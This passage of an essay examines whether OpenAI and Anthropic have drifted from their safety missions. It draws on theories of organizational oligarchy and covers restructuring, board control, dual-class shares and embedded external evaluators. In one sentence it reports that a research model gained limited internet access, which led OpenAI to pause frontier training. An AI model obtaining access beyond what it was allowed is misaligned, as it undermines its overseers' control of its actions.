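The attorneys general dealt with part of this objection. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Humanity therefore has a legal representative, even though it has no vote at OpenAI. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped its original plan after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general, who then attached conditions to the new one.

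The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, including lobbying, they can weigh the mission against profit.

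OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation held a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it lost its claim to all profits above the caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the old caps or of the warrant.

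OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. But the charity's certificate of incorporation, not the tax filing, sets the directors' duties, and by 2020 it already gave the purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general still interprets the mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". The limits on profit are a better guide to what changed.

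The Foundation's powers depend on people who also run the company. *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the company's board. OpenAI promised to move a second director off the company's board within a year, but six of the eight would still sit on both boards and so be supervising themselves.

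The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI has safeguards against this, but some of them also rely on the company. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. Kolter may attend that board's meetings and must receive the same information it does. He is in a better position than the outside directors were in 2023, but he still learns mostly what managers choose to tell the board. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, which leaves time for a lawsuit but doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

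Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. In *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board did try in November 2023, but it failed, which supports Weissman's claim more than it undermines it.

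Musk's lawsuit, which sought $150 billion according to Tabios, failed and did not undo any of this. The jury's verdict is weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI's purpose changed, because an organization can change its goals without breaking the law.

### Who gained from the changes

If OpenAI's purpose did shift, amoral drift is an alternative to Michels's explanation. Hart and Zingales use the term for the way market pressure and weak legal protection erode a company's social mission. They had publicly traded companies in mind. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, since one person's shares will not decide the outcome. The directors expect this, so they pollute first to keep the bidder away. Even without a bidder, directors often believe that the law requires them to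 maximize shareholder value.

Because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, the Harvard chapter, written before the October 2025 restructuring, adapts the theory. It replaces scattered shareholders with "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. At OpenAI these included researchers, who have scarce skills, and Microsoft, which supplied computing power. The company's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares about a year apart, which gave the staff a strong reason to favor growth.

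The chapter builds on Hart and Zingales, not Michels, so the comparison with him is an interpretation. Superstakeholders, like Michels's leaders, are powerful because they are indispensable. But Michels predicts changes that protect the leaders' positions, whereas amoral drift would lead to changes that serve people with money at stake.

The end of the profit caps fits amoral drift better. It benefited investors and employees with shares, and some investors had made their funding conditional on a simpler structure. Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company, so he had no obvious financial gain from the change. The new capital may have kept the organization growing and its leaders in place, as a follower of Michels could argue, but any successful fundraising would do the same, so this doesn't help to choose between the accounts.

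Under OpenAI's old structure, Microsoft had no rights to AGI technology, and the charity could have decided not to sell it at all. Both restrictions are gone. Microsoft plainly gained, but so did OpenAI's managers, who are now free to sell AGI.

The voting rules fit Michels better. The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of shares. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights in February 2025, three months before its reversal, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Companies often use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Other shareholders can help remove a director only by a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26 percent, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have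 to support it. Since the Foundation's board and the company's are nearly identical, this arrangement protects the sitting directors from investors, including Microsoft. Not For Private Gain notes that this protection would be the arrangement's main effect if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal primarily to the company.

However, the attorneys general and the campaigners also wanted the charity to keep control, in their case to protect its mission. The same rule can protect a mission or the people in office, and its wording is not enough to tell which. OpenAI's first plan also counts against Michels. It would have freed Altman from the kind of board that once dismissed him, but it would have given shareholders more say over his position. Leaders who cared mainly about their own security would have had reason to prefer the special shares from the start. Investors gained most of the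 money and the sitting directors kept most of the votes, so each account explains about half of the outcome.

### The planned listing and the 2026 pause

A stock market listing would create the scattered shareholders that Hart and Zingales described. OpenAI filed confidential papers for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying there was a lot to do on safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

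Giving up money for safety would count against both accounts, but investors were also becoming less interested. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but interest fell short. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Altman was sincere, though he may have been. If the listing goes ahead, a hostile bidder will still need the Foundation's consent, so pressure on directors is more likely to come from the share price and from employees who own shares.

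The charity's survival as a controlling body is better evidence against the claim that OpenAI's purpose changed. Michels expected laws to weaken before leaders do, but in 2025 OpenAI's leaders withdrew a plan to end the charity's control, which they had publicly defended. They withdrew it under pressure from public officials, which suggests that outsiders can slow goal displacement, but OpenAI's leaders may still have tended towards it. The same officials set the safety conditions, which neither Michels's theory nor the theory of amoral drift would have predicted.

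OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Losing that time was a real sacrifice for a lab in a race, and a company interested only in speed would not have made it. But the pause lasted less than two weeks, and a company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to keep its models contained. A longer pause in which OpenAI lost its lead would be stronger evidence, as would a release that the Foundation's committee blocked against management's wishes.

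The hardest test of OpenAI's purpose is its charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. The attorneys general had the company adopt the charter as its guiding principles. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so, according to Not For Private Gain, it is not legally binding. OpenAI has also not explained how it would decide that another project qualified, and the people making that decision would lose the most if one did.

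## What has kept organizations from oligarchy, and whether AI labs have it

The pressure that changed OpenAI's plans in 2025 came mostly from outside, from two attorneys general. A few organizations have restrained their leaders from within, and sociologists have studied why they succeeded.

### Printers and cooperatives

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in the decade after the Second World War, interviewed more than 400 members, and published the results as *Union Democracy* (1956). Two permanent parties competed for the union's offices, and each was eager to expose the other's misconduct. The top posts changed hands fairly often, and ordinary members took an active interest in union politics.

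Tolbert and Hiatt list the features the three sociologists thought had kept this system going. Members could call a referendum, so the leaders did not fully control the agenda. Members also elected leaders directly rather than through a small group of delegates, whose votes are easier to secure. Officials earned little more than working printers, so losing office was not the "financial disaster" that Michels described. Printers also worked odd hours, so they socialized with one another and talked about the union.

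The printers' union disproves the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, but it offers little guidance on how to prevent it. These features occurred together in one union, and Tolbert and Hiatt conclude that nobody can separate their effects. The union's tolerance for opposition also grew out of unusual events in its history, which another organization cannot copy.

Some of the same features appear in cooperatives. Joyce Rothschild-Whitt (1979) studied organizations owned and run by their employees. The lasting ones rejected delegation, the first step in Michels's argument, and made all key decisions by consensus. They kept rewards nearly equal, offered little chance of a career, rotated jobs, and expected members to share what they knew, so nobody's expertise became a source of power. Tolbert and Hiatt doubt that many organizations could do without delegation. Rothschild-Whitt was also describing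 an ideal type, which doesn't tell us how many cooperatives had these features and became oligarchies anyway. Still, small pay gaps appear in both studies, which makes it somewhat more likely that they matter.

Training does not have to widen the gulf between leaders and members, though Michels thought the SPD's school did. Paul Osterman (2006) studied a campaigning organization that had an oligarchic leadership but trained its volunteers to take part and to question policy. The volunteers stayed heavily involved.

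### Two studies of wikis that disagree

Wikis, websites that any visitor can edit, remove several of Michels's causes of oligarchy. Thousands of people can confer without a meeting hall, every change leaves a public record, and the leaders are unpaid. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, tested whether a small group still ran Wikipedia. He followed one important policy, the rule that articles must rest on reliable published sources, from August 2003 to the end of 2006. He counted editors as powerful if their changes to the policy survived.

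Only 81 editors made substantial changes or took part in disputes about them. Other editors challenged 57 percent of the edits, and only 14 percent of the challenged edits survived in the short term. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers such as deleting pages, were not significantly more likely to win. Experienced and active editors did slightly better, but experience and activity explained only about a tenth of the variation in results in most of Konieczny's statistical models. He concluded that if Wikipedia had an oligarchy, it was informal and weak.

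Konieczny's test compares winners and losers among the people who took part, so it cannot detect whether participation itself is limited to an oligarchy. Wikipedia then had more than four million registered editors and about 1,200 administrators, yet 33 of the 81 participants were or later became administrators. He is an administrator himself, and concedes that such low participation fits Michels's view that most members are happy to leave policy to a few.

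Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. They analyzed every edit from 2004 to April 2010 to 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host. This let them follow each wiki as it grew and test whether growth itself brings oligarchy.

Two of their measures bear on the control claim. When the logarithm of the number of contributors rose by one (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural), the odds of a wiki adding a new administrator were 19 percent lower. Administrators also did more of the administrative work. With total administrative activity held constant, a 1 percent increase in accounts went with a 3 percent increase in their contributions. For the purpose claim, Shaw and Hill counted how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors. A 1 percent increase in accounts went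 with a 5 percent increase in these reversals.

Shaw and Hill's results on control are more convincing than their result on purpose. Administrators who undo experienced contributors' work may be protecting their own interests or enforcing standards that most contributors want. Shaw and Hill also disagree with Konieczny, but he studied who won arguments, while they studied who held office and used its powers. Wikipedia may also be an unusual wiki. Shaw and Hill found that some of the wikis they studied were more democratic than others, but couldn't explain why.

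Konieczny partly attributes Wikipedia's resistance to oligarchy to its public records and unpaid leaders. But volunteers also ran the Wikia sites in public, so these two conditions cannot be enough to prevent it. Organized opposition, which the printers had, probably matters more, because votes and open records do little unless someone is ready to use them against the leaders.

Konieczny also describes a safeguard the printers lacked. Dissatisfied editors can legally copy the whole encyclopedia and start a rival, as Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger did with Citizendium. Wikipedia listed over a hundred such copies, though none came close to it in size. AI researchers can leave and start a rival too, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, but they cannot take the models or the computing power with them.

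### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to design a restraint on its managers in advance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors. It gained the power to elect a majority as Anthropic raised money, and now elects four of seven.

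Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain the reasoning in a post, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that the law did not yet constrain its makers, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. They wanted to commit the company to safety while still making profits for investors. The lawyers describe the whole arrangement as a "modest experiment". The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. A supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe". The required majority grows over time.

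Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such guardians may do too little, as critics usually worry, but may also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

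Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble", harm to investors and to the guardians' own mission, in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. They think Anthropic is much less likely to repeat it, because investors hold a "kill switch" over the trust. They acknowledge that the switch also makes the trustees less able to pursue the mission.

This theory is based on two failures, both of which also fit the control claim. Unilever kept operational and financial control of Ben & Jerry's and used it to defeat the directors. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. In each case the guardians had legal authority over a business that other people ran. They may have attempted too much, but they achieved very little, so the two cases are closer to the usual criticism than Fried and Reiter suggest.

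### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Under the new structure, the seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that these votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

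Fried and Reiter wrote before these plans became public. They expected new share issues to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for them to stop other investors from using the kill switch, but new issues cannot dilute the special share. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no kill switch in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. If the kill switch survives and votes are counted in the ordinary way, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders, two of whom run the company. The founders would then have a veto over ending the body that is supposed to supervise them.

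Employees may now also vote on one of the trust's four directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a staff vote if the trust appoints this director or removes them without alleging misconduct. The trust therefore chooses three directors freely, the founders elect three, and the staff may decide the remaining seat. This helps explain why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

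The staff vote resembles the printers' direct votes, but Anthropic's employees work for the managers, and those who own shares gain when the company grows. They may therefore side with management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

| Protective condition | Where researchers found it | At Anthropic since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Organized opposition | Two parties in the printers' union | Nobody competes for trustees' seats; trustees choose their successors |
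| Direct votes | Union elections and referendums | Founders hold 50.1 percent of votes; staff vote on limited matters |
| Small pay gaps | Union and cooperatives | Trustees have no stake; each founder owns about 240 million shares |
| Shared expertise | Job rotation in cooperatives | Trustees can request information; the company can withhold some |
| Members who know one another | Printers working odd hours | Possible among staff, but not among the public |

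The trust is strongest on pay, since the trustees would not lose a fortune by opposing management, and weakest on opposition. Trustees have to consult the chief executive about new trustees, and they have not always chosen outsiders as directors. In April 2026 one of the trust's four directors was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, although by October she held a seat elected by shareholders. At that point one of the trust's board seats was empty, so the board could tie three to three, and loops notes that the chief executive could break ties.

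Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to judge a company's conduct, but they may need to rely on Anthropic's staff for technical questions about AI models.

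A good argument for the founders' share is that a hostile bidder cannot buy control of Anthropic, which removes the takeover threat at the center of Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and their share expires once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share never expires. But until the founders' share expires, the mission's protection from investors depends largely on the founders, and the trust has limited power to protect the mission from the founders.

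### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its practice had been to pause work on a model that it might classify as dangerous. Fried and Reiter quote a Wall Street Journal report that it would now end this practice if a competitor released a comparable or better model. The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board, but it did not prevent the change.

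This is the clearest evidence for the purpose claim at Anthropic, because the company weakened a safety commitment that had become a burden. But market pressure explains the change at least as well as self-serving leaders do. Fried and Reiter attribute it to competition, and they argue that guardians at one or two firms do little good if rivals seize whatever those firms give up. A pause might not serve the mission if it only gave the lead to a less careful lab. However, every lab can use this argument to justify not stopping.

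According to Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents, Anthropic will slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. A common rule would keep a lab that slows down from falling behind its rivals, but if the labs' leaders wrote and enforced it themselves, they would be supervising one another, much as Michels's local party leaders nominated one another.

The outside assessors that both companies let in during autumn 2026 are a more promising addition. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish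 independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Managers' control of information hampered OpenAI's directors in 2023. Assessors weaken that control but don't supply the other protective conditions. They have no vote at either company and work there at the managers' invitation. Their findings will restrain managers only if trustees, directors or public officials act on them.

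### If AI does the work

Weber objected to Michels that leaders depend on the people they manage. In an AI lab, those people are staff who can quit or refuse to work. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If the plan succeeds, managers who want to ignore a safety rule will need the cooperation of fewer people. If Anthropic came to employ fewer people, fewer people would also share the staff vote.

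The same change could strengthen a board. The directors of a lab that ran mostly on AI could dismiss its chief executive and keep the company working, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023. But the directors would benefit only if they controlled the systems that did the work. If the chief executive's circle controlled those systems, its members would be indispensable in the way Michels described and would no longer need followers.

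Researchers have power for now because they are scarce. Fried and Reiter expect this power to deter OpenAI's directors from holding back a project, since key engineers could take the project to another company or start their own. Murati and Sutskever both founded competing companies after leaving OpenAI. But researchers can use this power against a board as easily as against management. If they lose it, managers will face one less check, though that check has not reliably protected the mission.

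Governments can restrain a lab whether or not it needs its staff, as the attorneys general showed when they changed OpenAI's restructuring. Fried and Reiter doubt that such officials will always have the will, means or political influence to enforce the changes they won. Officials have less power over Anthropic because its trust is not a charity. The trust agreement authorizes the company and large, long-standing stockholders to enforce it, and neither represents the public.
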